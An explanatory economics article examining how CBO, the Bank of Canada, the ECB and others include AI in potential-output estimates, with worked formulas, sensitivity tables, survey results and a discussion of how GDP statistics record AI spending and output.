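Official forecasters have begun to include AI in their estimates of potential output, but they assume its effect is small. CBO assumes that AI will raise US productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, and the Bank of Canada's staff assume 0.2 points a year for Canada. The Bank of Canada publishes its formula, so anyone can check which assumptions its estimate depends on.

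### The Bank of Canada's formula

Chernoff and colleagues adapt a method from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as drafting a contract or answering a customer's question. AI makes some of these tasks cheaper, and the effect on TFP is the average cost saving multiplied by the share of the economy where firms use AI. The Bank of Canada's version is

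TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × share of exposed tasks where AI pays × labour cost saving × labour share

= 0.29 × 0.45 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.020

The first two numbers mean that firms use AI in tasks that produce 13 percent of GDP. The last two mean that AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by 27 percent and that labour is 57 percent of their total cost, so the total cost falls by about 15 percent. A 15 percent saving on 13 percent of the economy is a gain of 2 percent. Chernoff and colleagues spread this evenly over ten years, which gives 0.2 percentage points a year.

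The effect on potential output should be somewhat larger, because higher TFP also encourages firms to invest. With a capital share of 0.3, a lasting 2 percent rise in TFP would raise output by about 2.9 percent once capital had grown in line with output.

The bank also assumed that the gain would arrive evenly over ten years. If firms adopted AI twice as fast and the whole 2 percent arrived in five years, TFP at that point would be 1 percent higher than the bank assumed, even if all four numbers in the formula were right.

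### Where the four numbers come from

The exposed share, 29 percent of GDP, comes from the bank's own research on Canadian jobs. A task counts as exposed if AI could plausibly do it or speed it up, and deciding which tasks qualify takes a lot of judgement. Other institutions use higher figures. Lane (2026), in *AI and the euro area economy*, reports that European Central Bank (ECB) staff take the range in the literature to be 40 to 50 percent of GDP.

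The second number is the share of exposed tasks where AI would save more than it costs. Acemoglu put this share at 23 percent, while the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used 60 percent. The Bank of Canada chose 45 percent as roughly the middle.

Acemoglu's figure of a 27 percent cost saving is based on early experiments with generative AI. Lane describes two experiments from that period. In one, access to ChatGPT cut the time people spent on professional writing tasks by 40 percent. In the other, an AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve 15 percent more issues per hour. The two results average close to 27 percent.

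Chernoff and colleagues say that their estimate reflects current AI capabilities and leaves out future advances. But the cost-saving figure comes from experiments with models far weaker than the ones firms can use now. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. They also give the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research. A model that can do this can also do tasks that weren't part of the early experiments, so 27 percent is probably too low as an average for the next ten years, even if the model doesn't save much more time on a routine customer call.

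The labour share of 57 percent comes from the same Canadian research as the exposed share. The labour share matters less to the disagreement because no plausible value for it would double the result.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate changes to two or three of them have a large effect on the result. The table shows results with some inputs changed and the rest kept at the Bank of Canada's values.

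| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years | Points per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of Canada's baseline | 2.0% | 0.20 |
| AI pays in 23% of exposed tasks | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| 50% of GDP is exposed | 3.5% | 0.35 |
| AI pays in 60% of exposed tasks and saves 40% of labour costs | 4.0% | 0.40 |
| All three higher values | 6.8% | 0.68 |

The fourth row is the Bank of Canada's upside case, which would add another 0.2 points a year to potential growth. The last row happens to match Aghion and Bunel's median estimate of 0.68 points a year. Acemoglu's estimate was no more than 0.66 percent over the whole ten years, which implies an exposed share of about 19 percent if we use the Bank of Canada's labour share. So the tenfold difference between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's could come from different inputs to the same formula, without any disagreement about how AI raises productivity. All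 of these versions assume that AI changes only part of the economy, and the formula becomes unreliable if AI can do most work.

The Bank of Canada also treats AI as a risk to employment in its estimate. Chernoff and colleagues cite research finding that workers in exposed occupations have a risk of unemployment 1.2 percentage points higher. Since about 29 percent of occupations are exposed, they allow for a rise of up to 0.3 points in the trend unemployment rate. This would lower potential growth by about 0.1 points a year, leaving potential output 0.4 percent lower by 2030, compared with 0.8 percent higher in the upside case.

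### What other institutions assume

AEI, a think tank in Washington, reports that CBO's forecast assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth between 2026 and 2036. That is about a twentieth of the potential growth CBO projects to 2030, and it would make US output about 1 percent higher after ten years than without AI. CBO (2026) finished the forecast on 3 December 2025, so it does not reflect how AI or the economy developed in 2026.

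ECB staff calculated several scenarios for the euro area, varying the exposed share of GDP and the speed of adoption. In the slow case, 40 percent of employees use AI after ten years, in line with earlier technologies, and annual TFP growth rises by about 0.2 percentage points. The fast case follows the ECB's survey of workers, in which the share using AI at work rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2025. In that case, annual TFP growth rises by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

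The slow case was already out of date when Lane presented it in March 2026, at least as a description of how many people use AI, because AI use in the survey had already reached 40 percent. But using AI does not mean using it much. About two-thirds of euro-area firms said their employees used it, but only 7 percent said they used it significantly.

The ECB's scenarios assume a productivity gain of 40 percent in exposed tasks. If that means 40 percent more output per hour, the labour cost of each task falls by 29 percent, which is close to the Bank of Canada's 27 percent. The ECB's higher figures would then come mainly from wider exposure and faster adoption.

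Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) collected estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy in *AI and the global economy*, written for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The median estimate was about 0.5 percentage points of TFP growth a year.

| Source | AI's contribution (points per year) | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | TFP |
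| CBO | 0.1 | Productivity |
| Bank of Canada | 0.2 | TFP |
| ECB staff | 0.2 to 0.4 | TFP |
| Median collected by the BIS | 0.5 | TFP |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | TFP |
| OECD | 0.4 to 1.3 | Labour productivity |

The OECD's range is for countries where many jobs are exposed to AI and adoption is wide, such as the United States and Britain. It measures labour productivity rather than TFP, so it is not directly comparable with the others. Private forecasts are higher. In 2023 Goldman Sachs projected 1.5 points a year of extra labour productivity growth, and McKinsey projected up to 3.4 points from AI combined with other automation. Anthropic, which develops AI models, has published three scenarios. In the most modest one, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, compared with about half a percent at CBO's rate.

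CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, but its figure for AI is near the bottom of the published estimates. A budget office has reasons to be cautious. Economists who expect AI to have no effect are unlikely to write papers estimating it, so the median of published estimates may be too high. Most of the gains over ten years may also come at the end. But CBO's 0.1 points is the result the Bank of Canada's formula gives with Acemoglu's adoption figure, which assumes that AI is cost-effective in fewer than a quarter of the tasks it could help with. That assumption was defensible in 2024 but is harder to defend now that the models and their use have spread so much.

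### Has US productivity growth already risen?

If AI were adding much more than CBO assumes, some of the effect might already be visible. Musalem noted in May that US labour productivity had grown strongly in mid-2025 and then slowed. The table shows growth since then, at annual rates.

| Quarter | Growth in output per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
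| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% |

In the latest figures, US productivity rose by 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and labour costs per unit of output fell by 0.7 percent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Greenspan would have looked for falling unit labour costs in the 1990s, but one quarter is weak evidence. Manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.3 percent, and manufacturers' unit labour costs rose by 2.7 percent.

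Such numbers can change quickly. Newsroom America reported the second-quarter figure as 1.4 percent in September, but by November the official figure was 2.1 percent, according to 金融界's *美国第三季度非农企业每小时产出按年率增3.6%，创一年来最快增速* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The 0.7-point revision is seven times CBO's allowance for AI.

Productivity grew by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This is almost halfway between the 1.5 percent that Williams gives for slow periods and the 3 percent for fast ones, so it hardly helps to show which kind of period this is.

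Economists at the St. Louis Fed estimated a 25 percent probability that the US economy was in a high-growth period in the first quarter of 2026. They used a regime-switching model, which assumes that productivity growth alternates between a high average and a low one. Each new observation changes the odds according to how well it fits each average. In a simplified form,

new odds = old odds × (likelihood of the new figure if growth is high) / (likelihood if growth is low)

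Suppose the two averages are 3 and 1.5 percent, annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points around them, and the swings in different quarters are independent. Growth in the second and third quarters of 2026 averaged 2.85 percent, close to the high average. This raises the probability of the high average only from 25 to 29 percent, because growth over half a year is so erratic. Growth would have to stay at 3.6 percent for five quarters to raise the probability from 25 to 50 percent, and for almost four years to raise it to 90 percent. The actual model is more elaborate, but any model has to use the same erratic data.

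Musalem argued that monetary policy needs stronger evidence than a 25 percent probability. That is a reasonable argument against cutting interest rates now, but a weaker one for leaving AI out of estimates of potential output. A one-in-four chance of a 1.5-point acceleration raises expected growth by almost 0.4 points a year, several times CBO's allowance for AI.

Even if growth is faster, AI may not be the cause. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup mostly reflects changes that came before generative AI was widely used. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter. Musalem offers a similar explanation: firms had been investing in many kinds of automation for several years because labour and other costs were rising quickly.

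Some evidence suggests an effect at a smaller scale. Musalem cites research by St. Louis Fed economists that found higher productivity growth in occupations where people use AI more. Aldasoro and colleagues report that countries better prepared for AI in 2023 had faster productivity growth over the next two years. The country comparison is less convincing, because countries with good digital infrastructure and many skilled workers might have grown faster anyway.

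A small effect is also what the Bank of Canada's formula would predict at this stage. If firms used AI in 7 percent of exposed tasks, borrowing the ECB's figure for firms that use it significantly, the total gain so far would be

0.29 × 0.07 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.003

or 0.3 percent of output. This is a very rough figure, since a share of firms is not a share of tasks. But a gain of that size, spread over two or three years, would be impossible to see in productivity data that can swing by 1.5 points from one year to the next. The national accounts may also miss some of what AI produces. The lack of a visible effect is therefore poor evidence that AI will add little over the next ten years.

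### What economists expect by 2030

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast the US economy under different assumptions about how capable AI becomes. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with very accurate records, and members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

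The respondents chose between three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of the freelance software jobs that take such a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave the three scenarios probabilities of 38.6, 47.4 and 14.0 percent, respectively.

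They then forecast growth both overall and if the rapid scenario comes true. The forecasts for 2030 are averages for 2025 to 2029.

| Economists' median forecast | TFP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2030 | TFP growth, 2050 | GDP growth, 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 1.2% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Rapid scenario | 2.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |

CBO's forecast of TFP growth over the same five years averages 0.82 percent. The economists therefore forecast growth about 0.4 percentage points higher than CBO's overall, and 1.2 points higher if AI progress is rapid. Not all of this difference is due to AI, because they may also disagree with CBO about immigration, tariffs and other factors.

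Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected that machines that surpass people at most tasks would raise GDP growth only to 3.3 percent. The most common reason they gave was that businesses take a long time to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity and computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. The most optimistic fifth of respondents tended to expect scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles.

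Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. This makes tracking AI capabilities a less promising way to improve official estimates, because two economists could agree completely about those capabilities and still arrive at very different estimates of potential output.

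Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and less cited than those who didn't. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, with little effect. The respondents were very uncertain about the rapid scenario. For 2030, the median economist's 10th and 90th percentile forecasts of GDP growth were 1.2 and 5.5 percent. The survey closed in February 2026, and models have since continued to take on longer tasks, so the same economists might now give the slow scenario a lower probability.

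### How large the error could become

Suppose an authority assumes that potential output grows by 2.1 percent a year, as CBO does, and keeps that assumption for five years. If potential actually grows by 3.1 percent and output keeps up with it, the true gap is zero throughout. The authority's estimate of the gap after five years is

100 × (1.031⁵ / 1.021⁵ − 1) = 5.0 percent

Under the Taylor rule, this makes the interest rate 2.5 points too high. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates.

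| True potential growth | What would produce it | Estimated gap after five years | Error in the Taylor rule's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2% | AI adds 0.2 points a year instead of CBO's 0.1 | +0.5% | 0.2 points |
| 2.5% | AI adds 0.5 points a year, the BIS median | +2.0% | 1.0 point |
| 3.1% | A one-point error in trend growth | +5.0% | 2.5 points |
| 3.3% | Economists' GDP forecast for the rapid scenario | +6.0% | 3.0 points |

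The choice between CBO's figure and the Bank of Canada's hardly matters for interest rates over five years. It would change the estimated output gap by half a point, while real-time estimates of the US gap since 1993 have been wrong by 1.2 points on average for reasons other than AI. With the BIS median, the error from AI alone would reach 1.2 points after three years.

The last two rows probably overstate the error, because low inflation would make an authority doubt such a large gap, and a higher neutral rate would offset part of the effect on interest rates. But trend growth rose about as much in the 1990s as it does in the rapid scenario, and forecasters took about five years to recognise the increase.

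An authority could also make the opposite mistake. If it raised its estimate of potential growth to 3.1 percent because of AI and the true rate stayed at 2.1 percent, after five years it would estimate an output gap of −4.8 percent that did not exist, and the Taylor rule would set interest rates 2.4 points too low. Policymakers made this kind of error in the 1970s. CBO's small allowance for AI protects well against repeating it, because if AI added nothing, CBO's estimate of potential output would be only about half a percent too high after five years.

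## What limits output when AI can do people's work?

CBO and the Bank of Canada assume that AI will make workers somewhat more productive. Their Cobb–Douglas production function is poorly suited to representing computing power that replaces workers. In that function, an economy cannot grow for long just by adding machines, because it runs short of people to work with them. If AI could do people's work, growth would depend much more on how fast firms could add chips, electricity and data centres.

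If a country kept adding machines but not workers, each new machine would add less to output than the last, but machines would still wear out in proportion to their number. Replacing old machines would eventually use up everything the country invests. In the long run capital can grow only as fast as output, which gives

growth of output = growth of hours + growth of TFP / (1 − α)

With a capital share (α) of 0.3, TFP growth of 1 percent and constant hours, output grows by about 1.4 percent a year, however much the country saves.

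Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, contrast this with an economy in which machines can do everything people can:

Y = A · K + B · L

Here A is the yearly output of one unit of machinery, and B is the output of one hour of work. Once machines produce nearly everything, output grows at the rate s·A − d, where s is the share of output that the country invests and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose a machine's yearly output equals its value, the country invests 20 percent of its output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. Output then grows by 15 percent a year without new workers or technology.

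### How easily machines replace people

Most estimates suggest that machines today replace people even less easily than the Cobb–Douglas function assumes. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function covers that case as well as the two above:

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Output, capital and labour all start at 1, and a is capital's initial share of income. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms switch between machines and people. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to machines, firms use about σ percent more machinery per hour of work. Machines and people mostly complement each other when σ is below 1 and mostly substitute for each other when it is above 1. As σ approaches 1, the production function becomes Cobb–Douglas.

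Suppose AI capital starts with a 30 percent share of income and rises tenfold, while labour stays fixed. Output becomes

- 1 / (0.3/10 + 0.7) = 1.37 if σ is 0.5
- 10^0.3 = 2.00 if σ is 1
- (0.3 × √10 + 0.7)² = 2.72 if σ is 2

| Elasticity | Output after a tenfold rise in AI capital | Output after a hundredfold rise | AI capital's share of income after a tenfold rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 4% |
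| 1 | 2.00 | 3.98 | 30% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 13.69 | 58% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never rise above 1.43 however much computing power firms add.

An authority that kept the capital share at 30 percent would calculate that potential output had doubled in all three cases. Its estimate would be 46 percent too high if the true elasticity were 0.5 and 27 percent too low if it were 2. Growth accounting would attribute the difference to TFP, which would appear to fall by 31 percent at the lower elasticity and rise by 36 percent at the higher one, although technology had not changed. Statisticians can avoid most of this error for past years by recalculating the shares annually, as BLS does, but forecasters have to assume future shares.

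The effect of a small increase in AI capital is a poor guide to the effect of a large one. If AI capital rises by 10 percent instead of tenfold, output rises by 2.8 to 3.0 percent under all three elasticities.

The elasticity also affects how much output the unemployed could add. At the start of the example, 1 percent more hours would raise output by 0.7 percent. After the tenfold rise in AI capital, the same increase in hours would raise output by 0.96 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 0.42 percent if σ is 2. A given number of unemployed people could therefore mean a much larger or smaller output gap than Okun's law suggests.

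The 30 percent starting share is far above computers' current share, which is about 3 percent of income in US private business. With a 3 percent starting share, a tenfold rise in computing capital would raise output by 3, 7 or 13 percent.

### The case for slow gains

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the income share of computers as evidence that the elasticity is below 1. The share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though chips now hold 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew. If computing capital grew by 20 percent a year, it would add 0.60 percentage points to annual growth at the 3.0 percent share, but a forecaster who still used the 4.3 percent share would estimate 0.86.

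The direct estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour that Jones and Tonetti cite are all below one. A review found an average of 0.3, and two recent studies found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

In their model, production consists of many tasks, all of them essential. A machine can fully replace a person within a task, but a great deal of one task cannot make up for too little of another. Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. In a standard example, the failure of one seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but that its user is not 100 million times more productive.

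Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI taking over half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of GDP. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, GDP would rise by a little under a fifth.

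That last result is sensitive to its assumptions. With an elasticity of 0.75 instead of 0.3, GDP would more than triple. The calculation also assumes that displaced workers do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48 percent. The true figure would probably be lower, since not every programmer can become an electrician, but some would surely find useful work.

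Over time, weak links produce Baumol's cost disease. As machines make some things very cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on things that machines do not improve, such as kindergarten teaching or overnight care for dementia patients. If machines could never do 5 percent of tasks, infinite automation of the other 95 percent would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

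They also simulate growth over time, including the effect of automation on research. If machines across the economy keep improving at their past rate, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent, exceeds 6 percent by 2030, and becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people.

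One estimate behind these simulations has weak support. Jones and Tonetti had no data on how many tasks firms had automated since 1950, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate the number. From its answers, they calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation went at half the estimated pace, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

### The case for very fast growth

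Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists see as a serious constraint. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution, σ, come from decades in which machines could not do most office work, let alone research. They are good evidence about those machines, but AI could raise σ.

Trammell and Korinek argue that new kinds of work will not keep the supply of human labor as the limit on output forever. People have a finite set of abilities, and machines that matched all of them could also do any new job. These machines would not need to become cheap, because rising wages would eventually make them worth buying. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, adds that people could keep some work without holding back growth. In that model, the economy automates all the tasks that growth depends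 on, and output grows with computing power.

Natural resources would still be scarce, but they receive less than 5 percent of income, so capital's share could rise to 95 percent if machines could replace all labour. With the capital share α at 0.95, the long-run growth equation gives output growth of 20 percent a year from TFP growth of 1 percent, compared with 1.5 percent when α is a third.

Automated research could make TFP itself grow faster. A common equation for research is

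growth of A ∝ A^(−β) · R^λ

Here A is the level of technology and R is research effort. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. When people do the research, R can grow only as fast as the supply of researchers. If computers do it, R can grow with technology, so growth becomes proportional to A^(λ−β) and accelerates when λ is larger than β.

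Estimates of λ/β vary widely by field. Trammell and Korinek cite about 1/3 for the economy as a whole, which would not produce an explosion, but more than 1 for software and about 5 for semiconductors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses 0.39 for λ − β in AI software. At that value, software quality would have to double about 8.5 times before its growth rate rose tenfold.

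Progress in one field can also speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines both effects. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years.

The supply of virtual researchers could grow fast. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million of them, roughly the number of human researchers. The stock of these chips has been doubling about every ten months. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by 64.

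Researchers need experiments and data, some of which come only from real economic activity. If one experiment has to finish before the next can begin, a million extra researchers may not help much. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find that when automation depends on data, the last human tasks disappear very slowly, but growth can still become explosive as capital accumulates.

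Weak links seem the better guide to the whole economy for the next few years, because most firms still need people at many points in their work. They are much less useful over ten years or more, since they limit growth only while AI cannot do the scarce tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects the large gains only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. Past growth is little help in predicting when that will happen. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, incomes follow almost the same path for 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do everything.

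### Chips, electricity and buildings

An AI system that could do any job would still need chips, electricity and a building. If firms doubled their stock of chips but had only enough power to run 20 percent more of them, their usable computing would rise by 20 percent. CBO's capital index counts idle equipment as productive, which is reasonable for a factory but not for a data centre waiting for a power connection. If chips accounted for 3 percent of income, counting all the new ones would raise estimated potential output by about 2 percent, when the true increase would be about half a percent.

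According to a European Data Centre Association survey cited by Lane, insufficient energy supply, shortages of skilled staff and overregulation threaten to hold back investment. Lane expects AI's demand for electricity to push up energy prices until supply catches up. The staff shortage means that human labour can still limit growth even when AI does the office work, because people are needed to build the data centres.

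Trammell and Korinek are less worried about physical limits. Humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface, and information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of US GDP, so there is room to spend far more on it. These are good reasons to doubt that growth will run out of resources this century. But they don't help a central bank much in estimating potential output for next year, which is limited by the power stations that exist by then.

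Regulation can limit AI capacity by delaying construction, and it can also create a weak link. If the law requires a doctor to approve every prescription, the number of doctors limits the number of prescriptions, even if AI can make the decision. Such a law limits potential output while it is in force, and repealing it could raise potential output quickly without any advance in technology.

AI hardware also has a short useful life, because better chips soon make it obsolete. In the earlier example of machines that can do everything, output grew by 15 percent a year when 5 percent of machines wore out each year. If 20 percent wore out, growth would be zero, because replacements would use up all investment. Falling chip prices would offset part of the lost growth.

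Potential output can also fall because computers have short lives, whereas office buildings and railways last for decades after an investment boom ends. If firms stopped buying computers and lost 20 percent of their stock each year, they would have half of it left after about three years. With computers' share of income at 3 percent, that loss would lower potential output by 2 or 3 percent, and by much more if AI did a large part of the economy's work. An authority that kept extending the boom's trend after AI investment collapsed would report slack that no longer existed, as the Council of Economic Advisers did in the 1970s.

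### Does unused capability count as potential output?

AI can already do many things that most firms do not use it for. In May 2026 the economist Gad Levanon argued in *Economic Outlook* that this unused capability belongs in potential output. In his view, potential GDP has risen sharply, actual GDP is far behind, and catching up will be the main development in the US economy for several years.

Levanon defines potential output as what the economy could sustain if firms used existing technology to the normal extent. The average firm always lags behind the best ones, so potential is the output the best technology allows, minus the usual shortfall from that lag. When technology suddenly improves, potential jumps and an output gap opens without any fall in demand. Levanon acknowledges that this definition is broader than CBO's.

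On the standard definition, potential output includes only what firms can produce now without raising inflation. Suppose firms normally produce 20 percent less than the best technology allows. An economy that could produce 1,250 with the best technology therefore produces 1,000. AI raises the maximum to 1,375, and on Levanon's definition potential output rises at once to 80 percent of that, or 1,100. A year later, firms have adopted enough AI to produce 1,010 without raising inflation, and they are actually producing 1,020. With inflation at 2 percent, the Taylor rule gives very different interest rates:

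| Definition of potential output | Potential | Output gap | Interest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output with normal adoption of the best technology | 1,100 | −7.3% | 0.4% |
| Output firms can sustain now without raising inflation | 1,010 | +1.0% | 4.5% |

A central bank that used the first definition would cut interest rates almost to zero in an economy that was already overheating. Levanon does not recommend this. *Economic Outlook* says AI will give the Federal Reserve more room to cut rates if supply grows faster than demand, and forecasts that this will mostly happen after 2026.

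The standard definition suits interest-rate decisions better because the gap is supposed to show what would happen if people spent more. In 1961, more spending would have put idle workers and machines to use. But an insurance company that has not yet reorganised its claims department around AI has to hire people or pay overtime to handle extra claims, which raises its costs. Cheap credit might help it buy an AI system, but training, new procedures and power connections would do more to close Levanon's gap.

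Adoption can take a long time. Brault, Yang and Haghighi note in *AI Paradox* (2026) that electricity did not raise productivity growth in US manufacturing until the 1920s, about 40 years after the first central power station opened. They also cite research finding that US manufacturers become less productive at first when they adopt AI. Some of the unused capability may not be worth adopting, because automating a task can cost more than it saves.

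However, the boundary between the two definitions is less clear for AI than it was for electricity. Firms can get AI over the internet almost immediately, and many already pay for tools that their staff rarely use. If such a firm could meet a rise in orders by using these tools more, the unused capacity is slack on the standard definition too. A shortage of workers might also persuade firms to adopt AI sooner. A central bank needs to know how much of the unused capability firms could put to work before extra spending raised prices, and there is no good estimate of that.

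Levanon's concept is more useful for forecasting how fast potential output will grow. If firms in the example took five years to go from 1,010 to 1,100, potential growth would be about 1.7 percentage points a year higher than otherwise. This would matter greatly to a budget office making a ten-year projection. For a central bank, it could be a reason to set higher interest rates, whereas the −7.3 percent gap suggests lower ones. If households and firms expected the faster growth, the neutral interest rate would rise, as Broaddus argued in the 1990s.

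## Do the national accounts record the capacity AI adds?

The national accounts, the statistics behind GDP, record most of the money that firms spend on building AI, but much less of what AI can do. They have no separate line for AI, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. (BEA is the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP.) AI spending is spread over computers, software, research and cloud services, and how a purchase affects GDP depends on who makes it and why.

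### Where AI appears in GDP

GDP adds up purchases by final users:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

A new data centre counts as investment, but much of its equipment is imported, and statisticians subtract imports from GDP because they were produced abroad. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) calculated the effect for the first quarter of 2025, when US investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 104 percent. Technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to GDP growth before they subtracted imported equipment, and about 0.3 points afterwards. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) suggests that AI may therefore matter more to the economy than the headline figures imply.

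A server made in Mexico adds nothing to US GDP when an American firm buys it, but it adds as much to the US capital stock as a server made in Texas. Potential output can therefore rise by more than AI's contribution to GDP growth suggests, even if the statistics are correct. Carpinelli and colleagues also mention that statisticians may misclassify some servers as supplies that firms use up within the year, which would leave those servers out of both investment and the capital stock.

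Training a model counts as research and development, which statisticians treat as investment in an intangible asset. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a telecommunications company that does $50 of research on AI for customer service and then builds $50 of software with it. The company sells neither, but GDP rises by $100. Statisticians usually value such assets at what they cost to make. If a company learns to train an equally good model for a third of the cost, its investment will seem to fall by two-thirds, unless the price index for research also falls.

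AI services that firms buy to make something else are intermediate inputs. In another example from Highfill and colleagues, a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI coding tool and sells the resulting software for $100. The AI provider adds $25 to GDP and the software company adds $75, the difference between its sales and its purchases. GDP is $100, the same as if the company had written all the code itself. A tenfold improvement in the tool at the same price would change GDP only if the company produced more software, or better software that statisticians recognised as better.

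Most people who use AI don't pay for it. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, put OpenAI's subscribers at about 15.5 million out of 400 million weekly users in May 2025, so about 96 percent of users paid nothing. Household consumption does not include their use. AI can even reduce GDP. If a patient gets an answer from a chatbot instead of paying a doctor for it, recorded output falls even though the patient is no worse off.

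Nobody knows how much AI output goes to final users. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share does. They calculate that a rack of AI servers costing about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the spending on them. If most customers are firms using AI as an intermediate input, the direct addition to GDP will be much smaller.

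### Estimating AI output from electricity use

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimated how much AI the United States produces, including the free services. They worked from the computing power that AI uses:

1. They started with the electricity used by AI data centres. Each type of chip draws a known amount of power, so electricity use and the mix of chips show how many hours the chips ran.
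2. They multiplied those hours by the price of renting each chip. This put spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Computing power grew even faster than spending, by more than 200 percent a year, because newer chips do more for each dollar.
3. They assumed that half the computing went into training and research and half into inference, which means running finished models for users.
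4. For inference, they followed the lowest price at which customers could buy a given level of performance on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. The price per token, a fragment of a word, fell by 97 percent a year, a factor of 35. Answers also became 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a given result fell by a factor of about 16, or 94 percent.
5. For training, they used an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given performance by about two-thirds a year.

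Steps 4 and 5 supply the deflators, the price indexes that convert spending into real output. In 2025 spending on inference grew 2.4-fold and each dollar bought about 16 times as much, so real output grew about 39-fold, or by 3,754 percent. Training output grew by 788 percent. With equal weights, the growth of total AI output was

(3,754 + 788) / 2 = 2,271 percent

Korinek and McKelvey checked their spending figures against data on chip sales and found them broadly consistent. The equal split between training and inference has much weaker support because it rests on anecdotal evidence. They also assumed that AI companies' profit margins on inference stayed about the same. If the companies cut prices by accepting lower margins, part of the 94 percent would not reflect better technology.

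### Does a higher benchmark score mean more output?

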